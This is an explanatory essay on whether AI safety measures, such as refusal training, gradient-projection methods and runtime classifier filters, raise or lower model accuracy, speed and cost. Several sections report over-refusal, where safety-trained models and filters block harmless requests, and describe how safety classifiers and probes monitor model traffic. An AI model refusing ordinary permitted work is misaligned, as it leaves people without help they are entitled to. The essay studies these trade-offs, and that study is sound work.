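# Do safety measures make AI systems faster or more accurate?

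## What it means to say that safer AI performs better

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) claim that safer systems also perform better, for example by diagnosing illnesses more accurately or getting through a company's accounts faster. They sometimes give a figure, such as a gain of 24%, but searches of the web, the news and research preprints turned up no published source for that figure. Others believe the opposite, that safety measures make AI systems slower and weaker.

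Both beliefs mostly concern large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, which generate text from patterns learned during training. A safety measure is anything that someone adds to such a system to reduce harm. It may be further training, a rule about which requests to refuse, a filter, a check on answers, or a limit on the system's access to, for example, a bank's payment software. Capability is how well the system does a given task, and researchers usually measure it as accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The claim that safer AI performs better means that adding a safety measure improves capability, speed or cost. Most versions of the claim don't specify the measure or the kind of improvement, and the answer depends heavily on both.

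### What "safer" and "better" can mean

A developer can call a system safer because it refuses requests that look harmful, or because it has a runtime filter, a separate classifier that screens requests or answers while people use the system and can block them. A system can also be safer because it declines to answer when it is unsure. In an example from an OpenAI paper on training models to behave beneficially, a user drafting a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease asks whether a certain clinical trial is real, and the model replies that it cannot verify the trial and retracts its earlier claim. "Safer" can also just mean wrong less often, which is a large part of safety in a hospital.

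A system can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. A group that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, analysed eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 questions and up to 192 models. According to an Italian news report, Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), the group found that a model's readiness to refuse, its truthfulness and its handling of requests whose risk depends on context were largely independent of one another. One of the benchmarks, HarmBench, gives higher scores for refusing harmful requests. A model can raise its score by refusing more requests of every kind, but it will then score lower on another benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

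Researchers also disagree about what counts as safety. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides trustworthiness into truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. Under that scheme, a model that stops inventing facts becomes more truthful but not safer. The division matters because training aimed at one of these qualities can degrade others, as it consistently did in recent studies cited in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI.

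"Better" also has several meanings. It can mean higher accuracy or fewer severe errors, and a system can have one without the other. A model that answers 99 questions correctly and then advises a patient to stop taking a necessary drug is 99% accurate but has made a severe error. "Better" can also mean lower latency (the time between a request and the finished answer), lower cost, or less time for the user to finish the job.

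Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and with some of these tablets it can damage the kidneys, so the right answer depends on which tablets he takes and how healthy his kidneys are. A system with no safety measures answers at once that a normal dose is fine, although it is dangerous for some people.

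Suppose the developer trains the system to refuse medical questions. It never gives this man a dangerous answer, and latency and computing cost fall because a refusal is short. But if the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, accuracy on such questions falls to zero, and the man spends forty minutes getting hold of a pharmacist. Suppose instead that the developer has the system ask which tablets he takes before it answers. The exchange takes longer and costs more, but the final answer is more likely to be right. With a runtime filter, he may get the same answer as before, slightly later, unless the filter misclassifies his question as one about drug abuse and blocks it. The developer could advertise any of these three systems as safer. Whether it also performs better depends on whether one measures errors, response time, computing cost or the total time the man spends getting an answer.

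### The matched comparison

To find out what a safety measure does, a researcher has to run a matched comparison, which means testing the same model with and without the measure and keeping everything else the same, including the questions, their wording, the number of attempts, and the scoring.

A team led by researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital and medical school in New York, published a study in September 2026. They gave 20 language models clinical cases together with an instruction that could conflict with the patient's safety. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* gives the example of an order to skip recommended follow-up blood tests to reduce workload. The model then chose among four actions, which included obeying, continuing the monitoring and asking a clinician for help. In some runs, the researchers added a brief safety reminder in one of three wordings.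 They ran each combination ten times and shuffled the order of the options. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports that potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% of responses without the reminder to 10.1% with it, and that they fell in 19 of the 20 models.

Since the reminder was what varied, the drop can be attributed to it. But the researchers tested only whether a model would go along with an unsafe instruction, which it may do even when it has all the relevant medical knowledge. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reminder makes models safer in one sense, but it doesn't show whether the same reminder would make them more accurate at diagnosis, or faster.

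People often support the claim that safer AI performs better with evidence of something else, such as that AI helps doctors. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* describes a study in which physicians with access to ChatGPT were no more accurate than physicians without it, but finished each case more than a minute faster on average. The study didn't compare AI with and without a safety measure, so even a large gain in accuracy would not have been evidence that safety measures help.

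A safeguard tested in this setting may not improve accuracy. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports a study in the medical journal *JAMA* on physicians who used AI tools with a built-in bias. The researchers found that the biased tools made the physicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that a common safeguard, showing physicians how the AI arrived at its prediction, did not reduce the damage.

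Other evidence compares different models and finds that a safe one outperforms another. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, found that most commercial models, including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, passed more than 85% of its safety tests and scored above 70% for helpfulness. The paper concludes that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, which seems right, since these models have both. But the models differ in size, training data and budget as well as in safety training. In every model series it tested, the paper found that larger models scored higher on safety. Larger models also tend to be more capable, so size could be raising both scores without any contribution from safety measures. Vendors often make this type of comparison. Aveni's *Safer by Design*, for example, claims that the company's financial model outperforms several larger models on safety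 metrics.

Even a comparison between two versions of one model can fail to isolate the effect of safety training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the public version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the base model it was built from, and discussed the results as a trade-off between safety and accuracy. But OpenAI had trained the public version both to follow instructions and to avoid toxic language and dangerous recommendations, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two kinds of training on medical scores.

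### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, called the safety tax in some papers, is the capability that a model loses because of a safety measure. "Alignment" here means making a system behave as people want. The NC State University press release *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses* describes minimising the tax as making an AI system safer "without significantly affecting performance".

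Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trace the study of the tax to Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, asked whether an aligned model has to be weaker than a raw one. They tested models of several sizes with and without a prompt, a passage of text placed before the user's request, that steered the model towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. The small models did worse with the prompt, but the two large ones, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did better with it on tests of writing computer code. Askell and colleagues therefore describe alignment bonuses, or rises in capability after someone adds a safety measure, as well as taxes. In the abstract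 on Anthropic's website, they claim more cautiously that modest interventions "do not compromise the performance of large models".

This matched comparison answered the question as Askell and colleagues had put it, by showing that an aligned model does not have to be weaker. But a prompt is one of the mildest safety measures, because it leaves the model's parameters alone. Even if the result holds, measures that change the parameters could still make a model much weaker.

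Three positions have developed since then. The first is that safety measures reduce capability. This is plausible because training a model to refuse changes the same parameters that it uses for everything else, so it may lose some of what it learned earlier. There is also experimental evidence from Xie and colleagues, who found that ordinary safety training cut one small model's average accuracy on reasoning tests from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the training data. Refusals and filters cause further losses whenever they block a harmless request.

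People who hold that safety adds capability reply that many techniques improve both. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, an essay by the technology company AE Studio, lists ten such techniques. One of them is Aligner, a small add-on model that corrects a larger model's answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest. AE Studio concedes that safety work may cost something at first but expects the cost to fall, as it did for precision-guided weapons, which went from million-dollar prototypes to affordable components. The position is most convincing where a wrong answer is itself the harm. In diagnosis, for example, a check that catches a dangerous mistake makes the system both safer and more accurate.

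The claim that safer AI performs better is unclear about what counts as better performance and what counts as a safety measure. Helpfulness ratings are not the same as accuracy, and an add-on that corrects answers is one more model to run, so it may improve quality but slow the system down. If any technique that improves answers counts as a safety measure, then safety improves answers by definition, and we learn nothing about the effects of refusals or filters.

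The remaining position is that the effect depends on the safety measure and the task. *PolicyAlign* (2026) gives a small example from finance. A model scored 42.00 on FinanceBench, a test of financial questions, before any safety training. After safety training with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, it scored 35.33. With the paper's own method instead, it scored 42.00, the same as before safety training. The paper reports a similar contrast in medicine. The method's inventors are not its most neutral testers, but the comparison shows that two ways of making the same model safer can affect its performance differently.

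The drawbacks of safety measures also vary from model to model. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares aligned and unaligned versions of four models. On one set of English prompts, the aligned version of Google's Gemma 3 refused 15% of the time and the unaligned version 1%. For Meta's Llama 3.3, the aligned version refused 7% of the time and the unaligned version 8%. Someone who had tested only Llama would have concluded that alignment does not make a model refuse more.

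Of the three positions, the last fits the measurements best, but it is uninformative unless it specifies the safety measure, task and model. It also suggests that a single safety score is a bad idea. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue on related grounds that evaluators should report capability and safety behaviour separately.

### Speed of development

"Faster" can also refer to the pace at which a laboratory builds its next model. If a laboratory stops training for two weeks for safety reasons, its next model will probably arrive later, but its current model will answer customers as quickly as before. The two kinds of speed can compete for the same resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a laboratory that wants more computing power for safety research can take it from its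 customers, who get less service while new capabilities arrive on the same dates, or from its capability research, which delays the new capabilities. Much of the argument about safety and speed in 2026 has been about the pace of development. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that leading companies were seeking a slowdown, while critics doubted that they could resist the money to be made by continuing. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of this pressure by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In it, firms race to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across a wide range of mental work, and whatever a firm spends on speed it cannot spend on safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.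 A firm that can credibly commit to going slower should lead its rivals to slow down too. Even if all of this is true of the race, it gives a hospital no reason to expect a safer diagnostic system to read a scan more slowly or more quickly.

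## How safety training changes a model's accuracy

In safety training, the developer shows a finished model examples of the behaviour wanted, most often harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjusts its parameters until it produces similar answers. The model's other skills depend on the same parameters, so the adjustment can weaken those skills.

### Why training on refusals affects other skills

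For each example, the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the desired one. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Finally, it changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next examples.

Each step of safety training also changes the model's other losses, such as its loss on mathematics, which nobody monitors during this training. If the safety and mathematics gradients point in roughly the same direction, the step improves the model's mathematics, and if they point in opposing directions, it makes the mathematics worse. If the gradients are at right angles, the step has no effect on mathematics, to a first approximation.

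In a toy model with two parameters, suppose the gradient of the safety loss is (2, 1) and the gradient of the mathematics loss is (−1, 0). One training step on the safety loss, with a step size of 0.1, moves the parameters by (−0.2, −0.1). This lowers the safety loss by about 0.5 and raises the mathematics loss by about 0.2. The entire rise comes from the change in the first parameter, because the second does not affect mathematics here. A real model has billions of parameters, and most of them probably serve many purposes.

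Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treat the alignment tax as forgetting of this kind, though they add that badly chosen data, poorly calibrated refusals and the quirks of benchmarks can contribute. They define the tax as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A model that falls from 60 to 54 has a tax of 6 points, while one that rises from 60 to 62 has a tax of −2, which is an alignment bonus.

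*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction but sets the result to zero whenever the score rises, so it cannot record a negative tax, or bonus. An average over many models would therefore show a tax even if the gains and losses cancelled out.

### The first measurements

The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, asked people to compare answers, trained a second model to predict their preferences, and then trained the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but its scores fell on several public language tests, including reading comprehension, choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, and translation from French. The researchers then mixed some of GPT-3's original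 training text into the updates to preserve the old skills. This shrank the losses and reversed one of them, but the model still trailed GPT-3 in reading comprehension and translation. Most of the training was aimed at following instructions, so the losses were not due to safety training alone.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained models of several sizes on human feedback about helpfulness and harm. The small models got worse on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when given no worked examples and did as well as before when given some. Askell and colleagues had found much the same pattern using only a prompt. Bai and colleagues changed the models' parameters, so their result shows that a large model can be trained this way without a general loss of accuracy.

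*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied the forgetting directly and compared ways to limit it. A very simple method worked best: averaging the model's parameters from before and after training. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried averaging on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, it recovered much of the lost ability to follow instructions but lost more than half of the safety gain on StrongREJECT, a test of how models respond to harmful requests. The instruction-following score was 64.33 originally, 57.30 after plain safety training and 61.74 after averaging. Mixing in 10,000 general examples, a method related to the InstructGPT remedy, did worse in their set-up. It also lost much of the safety gain, and instruction following fell to 53.42, below the score after plain safety training.

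### The loss in reasoning models

By 2025, attention had moved to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The paper usually cited for a large tax is *Safety Tax* (2025), in which Huang, Hu and colleagues trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, separately on two sets of safety examples. In the first, DirectRefusal, every harmful request comes with the same single line of reasoning, which says that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. The second is a sample from SafeChain, a dataset in which a reasoning model thinks at length about the request before it declines.

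The researchers measured reasoning on three tests: AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). To measure safety, they asked the model 1,000 harmful questions and had a second model judge whether the answers were harmful.

| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
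| s1.1-32B, no safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |

With SafeChain, the average fell by 7.09 percentage points, which is 11% of the original score. With DirectRefusal, it fell by 30.91 points, or 49%. This second loss was larger than the gain from reasoning training, so the model scored below the version that had never learned to reason at length. However, DirectRefusal made the model nearly harmless on the test for harmful answers, whereas after SafeChain it still gave a harmful answer to almost a third of the questions.

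The accuracy loss from DirectRefusal appears on all three tests and is far too large to be chance. It is also easy to explain, because the model works by reasoning at length and DirectRefusal trains it to stop after one line of reasoning. Xie and colleagues used the same data on a smaller model from the same family and found that the trained model kept repeating the stock phrases, even in reply to harmless requests.

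The 11% figure for the SafeChain loss is misleading because it comes from an average that counts three tests equally, even though one of them, AIME24, has only 30 problems. The model's AIME24 score fell from 40% to 30%, which is a fall from 12 correct answers to 9, and those three problems account for almost half of the 7-point drop in the average. Across all the questions in the three tests, the model got 586 of 728 right before the training and 548 after it, a relative loss of 6.5%.

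The training recipe was also severe. Huang and colleagues went through 1,000 safety examples five times and let every parameter change, with no general examples mixed in to protect other skills. Much less would have been enough to produce refusals. When Xie and colleagues trained the smaller model on just 10 DirectRefusal examples, its average score on three safety tests rose from 38.3% to 89.3%, compared with 99.5% for the full thousand. In another of their experiments, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as they added more of the plain examples. Some of the tax in such studies may therefore be the result of training long after the model has learned to refuse. (Ten examples have their own drawback, which is that the model may refuse far too much.)

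The loss of accuracy varied between models. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two more reasoning models built from the same base, using only GPQA. With SafeChain, DeepSeek32B lost 1.01 points, or two questions out of 198. Its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, a smaller safety gain than the first model's. LIMO32B lost 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. In these results, the loss of accuracy was not proportional to the gain in safety.

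Unlike Huang and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported in *SafeChain* that training on their data made reasoning models safer while preserving their performance, with some benchmark scores going up. The two results may be compatible. Jiang and colleagues used the full dataset of about 40,000 examples, while Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 harmful requests from it. Jiang and colleagues also trained DeepSeek models on reasoning that a DeepSeek model had written. That fits the tiny loss for DeepSeek32B, and Huang and colleagues suggest that examples disturb a model less when they resemble its own writing.

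### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on *Safety Tax*, turned that suggestion into a method called distribution-grounded refinement. They first ask the model to restate each piece of safety reasoning and each refusal in its own words. If a restatement is too long or comments on the task instead of doing it, they use the original text. They then train the model as usual.

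After ordinary training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B, the smaller model, averaged 18.5% on reasoning. When Xie and colleagues trained it on the same examples rewritten in its own words, it averaged 48.7%. Rewriting raised the average from 21.1% to 42.3% with a second training dataset, but only from 40.7% to 44.1% with a third, which had done the least damage. With DirectRefusal, rewriting lowered the average safety score only slightly, from 99.5% to 96.3%. Xie and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples in a set of 600. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten, which is good evidence that the wording of the examples matters.

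Most of the accuracy loss disappears, but even the best of these results is 9 points below that of the model without safety training, a relative loss of 16%.

Xie and colleagues got a result that points the other way when they repeated the experiment with QLoRA, a light form of training that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With rewritten data, the average safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7% and the reasoning average from 57.8% to 59.2%. With the original data and the same training method, the safety scores didn't change. It's hard to see why one dataset would work almost perfectly and the other not at all, so I would not rely much on these results until someone repeats the experiment.

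### Keeping safety updates away from other skills

A more direct approach is to change the update itself. In the toy model above, all the damage to mathematics came from changing the first parameter. If the training program removes that part of the step, the parameters move by (0, −0.1) and the mathematics loss does not change. But the safety loss then falls by only 0.1 instead of 0.5, so protecting the old skill slows the learning of the new one.

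Sun, Zhang and colleagues do this at full scale with a method called orthogonal gradient projection. The method computes gradients on 100 to 200 general examples for each skill it is meant to protect, and subtracts from every safety gradient the component that lies along them. It recomputes the general gradients every few steps because they change as the model changes. The method guarantees protection only for small steps and only for the skills included.

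When Qwen2.5-7B learned safety by imitating example answers, plain training raised its StrongREJECT score from 44.83 to 90.48 but lowered its instruction-following score from 64.33 to 57.30. With projection, the two scores were 87.37 and 63.03, so the model kept most of the safety gain and nearly all of its ability to follow instructions. Projection did little for AdvGLUE, a test with deliberately tricky wording, where the score fell from 77.55 to 69.48 without it and to 69.72 with it. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 73.50 to 72.00 after plain training, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

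Sun, Zhang and colleagues summarise each method by its "average gain" over the original model, which for Llama3.1-8B is as high as 24.93%. This figure is the mean of the relative changes on ten tests, four of which measure safety, so it could easily be misquoted as proof that safety training makes AI about 25% better. More than half of it comes from a single safety test, on which the score rose from 15.80 to 38.40. Another large part comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model's score there rose from 1.90% to 3.05%, a relative gain of 61%, though it still gets nearly every question wrong. On the other five capability tests, the average relative change is less than half of one percent. Nothing links this table to the 24% claim in circulation, but it shows how easily such a number can arise. Sun, Zhang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the aggregate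 alone.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect old skills in a related way with a method called NSPO. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by a table of parameters, W. They run 1,000 general examples through the model and collect the inputs, K, that reach each layer. They then allow only changes Δ to W for which ΔK = 0. This means (W + Δ)K = WK, so the layer's output stays the same for those inputs and can change only for other kinds, such as harmful requests. In practice, the condition holds approximately, because they also allow changes along directions that the general examples hardly use.

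Niu and colleagues tested two models three times each on seven general benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-7B, four scores rose and three fell, none by more than 0.04 points. On Llama3-8B, most changes were below one point. They report a largest drop of 2.67%, but their table includes a drop of 2.92 points on a test of instruction following. The success rate of attacks on HarmBench fell from 13.83% to 0.50% for Qwen and from 7.50% to 0.18% for Llama. In the same comparison, an older method, SafeRLHF, cut Qwen's score on a mathematics test from 74.80 to 44.63.

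This is the best evidence so far that safety training can cause almost no loss of accuracy. It comes from the method's inventors, and their proof that NSPO preserves general abilities covers only the 1,000 sampled examples, so it doesn't extend to skills missing from them. But the study used a matched comparison and repeated runs, and scores on most tests changed by only about as much as they varied between runs.

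Projection takes a little extra computing, but only once, during training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that plain safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, their projection method 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general data 4 hours 5 minutes. The trained model has as many parameters as before and takes as long to produce each word, so safety training changes response time only if it makes the answers longer or shorter.

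### Rewards that a grader can check

The remaining approach rewards good answers instead of supplying them for imitation. In training with verifiable rewards, the model tries a problem and gets a reward if the result passes a check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Sun, Liu and colleagues extend this to safety. Another language model grades whether the reasoning assesses the risk, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether a refusal offers a useful alternative. These grades are less verifiable than a test of whether a program runs, but they are more specific than a single verdict of safe or unsafe. The method also uses gradient projection and trains on mathematics and coding problems alongside the safety examples.

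Average capability rose from 45.94 to 47.39 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 73.35 to 73.84 for the one with 14 billion. It fell from 65.50 to 64.82 for the model with 7 billion, including a 6-point drop on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. That drop makes it hard to accept the paper's statement that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax.

The gains aren't clear evidence that safety training improves accuracy either, because the models also had extra practice in mathematics and coding, which would probably have helped them without any safety examples. When Sun, Liu and colleagues left out this practice, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.60 on MATH500 instead of 93.06. Isolating the effect of safety training would require a comparison with a second model that had the same practice but no safety training.

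*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of training method to an automated search. The system attacks a model, collects the attacks that succeed, tries several ways of training against them, and keeps the safest result that still follows instructions and answers harmless requests about as well as the original. It then repeats the process with the new version. The paper's four models are much more recent than those in most of this research.

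| Model | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 83.84 → 86.87 | 85.70 → 84.90 | 94.48 → 93.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 71.21 → 66.16 | 73.40 → 70.10 | 86.45 → 84.77 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.37 → 88.38 | 87.20 → 86.30 | 95.76 → 93.69 |
| Safin-1 | 72.22 → 73.74 | 77.10 → 79.40 | 90.05 → 88.25 |

Safety improved greatly, with the average success rate of an attack method not used in training falling from 86.01% to 31.45%. The effect on capability was mixed. Ministral lost 5 points on GPQA and 3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while Qwen gained 3 on GPQA and Safin gained on both. Each figure comes from a single run, and Qwen's gain amounts to six questions, so the individual changes could easily be noise. Instruction following fell by 1 to 2 points on all four models, which is harder to attribute to chance, particularly as the search was supposed to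 preserve it.

### Safety work during pretraining

All of these methods change a model that has already learned its skills. Safety measures can also be applied during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. The account of gradients above suggests that this should do less damage, because the model's general skills are still forming and pretraining keeps reinforcing them.

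O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material related to biological weapons from the training text, then trained matched models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the full collection. The filtered models were much less able to answer questions about the dangerous subject, and it was difficult to teach them the subject later. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The loss of capability within the filtered subject is intended, but it might affect a vaccine researcher. The safeguard is also incomplete, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt.

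Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added text instead of removing it. They trained models of the same size on extra synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, and the rate of misaligned choices in their tests fell from 45% to 9%. They describe the loss of general ability as small. The usual later training weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Both projects are promising, but few groups can afford the pretraining needed to check the results, and neither shows what happens in a model a hundred times larger.

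### Whether some loss is unavoidable

Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that there are limits to how far better methods can shrink the tax. Their theory concerns a developer who further trains an already safe model for some task and tries to keep it safe, either by including safety examples or by keeping the parameters close to their old values. This is the reverse of adding safety to a capable model, but safety and capability conflict in the same way.

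If the safety examples call for refusing a request and the task examples call for answering it fully, the model can't match both sets, because it can produce only one distribution of answers to that request. The more the sets disagree, the less closely it must fit at least one of them. If the sets involve different requests, a model flexible enough to treat those requests differently can match both. The limits therefore depend on how much the requests overlap and on how closely the safety examples used in later training resemble the original ones. For the strategy of staying near the old parameters, the theory also assumes that losses change smoothly around them.

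This argument is convincing where harmful and harmless requests really do overlap. A question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller may come from a nurse or from someone planning a murder, and if the wording is identical, no training method can make one answer right for both. But the argument doesn't explain why a model would get worse at competition mathematics, which no safety dataset trains it to refuse. The losses on AIME24 and MATH500 look more like side effects of crude training. The success of NSPO supports that reading, as does the finding that the same refusals do far less damage when they are written in the model's own words.

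Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, safety updates made with their projection do not harm reasoning, and that the remaining loss stays below a bound that depends on the size and number of the steps. The bound is not zero, and the proof does not cover skills outside the reasoning examples.

### From small open models to frontier models

Most of the experiments above used open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, because researchers outside the large companies can download and retrain them. Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, differ from these in ways that probably matter.

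How much accuracy a model loses in safety training depends partly on its size, and larger models tend to lose less. Xie and colleagues gave plain DirectRefusal training to a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. The average score on the three reasoning tests they used on both models fell by 69% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger. Bai and colleagues had also found that large models fared better. The trend isn't perfectly regular, however. In experiments by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, plain safety training lowered the instruction-following score by 24% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 6% for one with 3 billion, and 11% for one with 7 billion.

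Companies may also train their models differently. Most of these studies add safety last, in a short round of training on examples to imitate, with nothing to protect other skills. Huang and colleagues note that the makers of DeepSeek-R1 used reinforcement learning in the final stage and trained reasoning at the same time, and they leave open whether their findings extend to such training. A company can also test many versions and discard those that lost too much accuracy, which nobody does in an experiment designed to measure the loss.

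In the few results from very large models, accuracy changed little. When Sun, Liu and colleagues applied their method to the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29, a relative loss of 1.5%, though MMLU scores tend to change little anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exam questions of 73.7% before training on human feedback and 74.0% after, although the same training made the model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it was right. Outsiders again cannot separate the effect of the safety training from that of the helpfulness training, because companies seldom release the version of a frontier model from just before its safety training.

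## What refusals and runtime filters cost

A runtime filter doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't make the model worse at mathematics. It does add a little computation to every request, and it blocks some harmless requests that the model would have answered. These effects are easier to measure than those of safety training, because a company can test the same model on the same questions with and without the filter.

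### One request, step by step

Suppose a woman pastes her blood test results into a chatbot and asks what a raised liver enzyme means. In a system with filters at both ends, a classifier first scores how likely her message is to concern a forbidden subject, such as making biological weapons. If the score is below the developer's threshold, the main model writes an answer. A second classifier then scores the answer, either once it is complete or as the words appear. If both scores stay below the threshold, she gets her answer. Otherwise the system refuses or uses a fallback, meaning another, usually weaker, model answers instead.

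Both classifiers use computing power on every request, including harmless ones, but they don't have to add much delay. The first can run while the main model starts work, and the second can check the answer as the main model produces it. The delay is longer if the second classifier needs the complete answer, because the woman sees nothing until the main model has finished. If the classifier then blocks the answer, the computing power used to produce it is wasted and the fallback model has to start from the beginning.

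A system loses correct answers when its classifier blocks harmless requests. If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks can be harmless. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and the classifier blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It will block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Raising the threshold for blocking would let many of these through, but also more harmful ones.

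### Accuracy and latency with a fallback

If f is the share of requests that the system diverts to the fallback model, then:

Accuracy = (1 − f) × main model's accuracy + f × fallback's accuracy

If a system diverts 5% of requests from a main model that is right 80% of the time to a fallback that is right 70% of the time, its accuracy is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 70% = 79.5%. The loss is half a percentage point, which is the share of requests diverted times the gap in accuracy between the two models. If the system refused those requests instead, and the test counted refusals as wrong answers, accuracy would be 76%, a loss of four percentage points, or eight times as much.

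The formula is exact only if the first accuracy is measured on the requests the main model keeps and the second on those the fallback receives. Developers usually know only each model's average over all requests, and a filter doesn't divert requests at random. If it tends to divert hard requests, or those on which the main model has the biggest advantage, the real loss will be larger than an estimate based on the averages.

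The corresponding formula for time is:

Expected latency = filter time + main model's time + f × extra time for a diverted request

If the filters add 0.2 seconds, the main model takes 10 seconds, and one request in twenty is diverted and takes 6 seconds more, the average wait is 0.2 + 10 + 0.3 = 10.5 seconds. Most people wait 10.2 seconds, and one in twenty waits 16.2. Diverting a request can also save time if the first classifier catches it before the main model begins and the fallback is faster. A refusal at that stage is faster still, so a company could lower its average latency by refusing more requests.

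### How much computing the checks use

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a filter system made up of two classifiers. They are trained on a large number of example conversations, which a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. The system increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or roughly one extra refusal in every 260 requests.

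A classifier can run on separate machines at the same time as the main model, so the extra computing doesn't necessarily make the wait proportionally longer. The company still has to pay for those machines.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which uses much less compute because it doesn't run a full classifier on everything. As a model processes text, it produces intermediate numbers called activations, which a very small classifier called a probe can check with almost no extra compute. A larger classifier examines the conversation only if the probe finds something suspicious. If the larger classifier alone would add 24% to the compute for a request, and the probe passes on one request in twenty, the average addition is 1.2% plus the tiny amount the probe uses. Anthropic puts the actual overhead at about 1%. The system refused 0.05%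 of real traffic, which in the example above would mean about 500 harmless requests per million instead of 9,999.

OpenAI reported a higher figure. When it released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model for classifying content, in October 2025, it wrote that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. The models that do this work reason through a written policy before judging a piece of content, which takes far more compute than a probe. The 16% is a share of total compute, whereas Anthropic's 23.7% is an addition to the compute needed to run the model. Measured Anthropic's way, OpenAI's figure would be 19%. It is also a maximum, and OpenAI has described starting a launch with strict, compute-intensive checks and relaxing them as it learns more about the risks.

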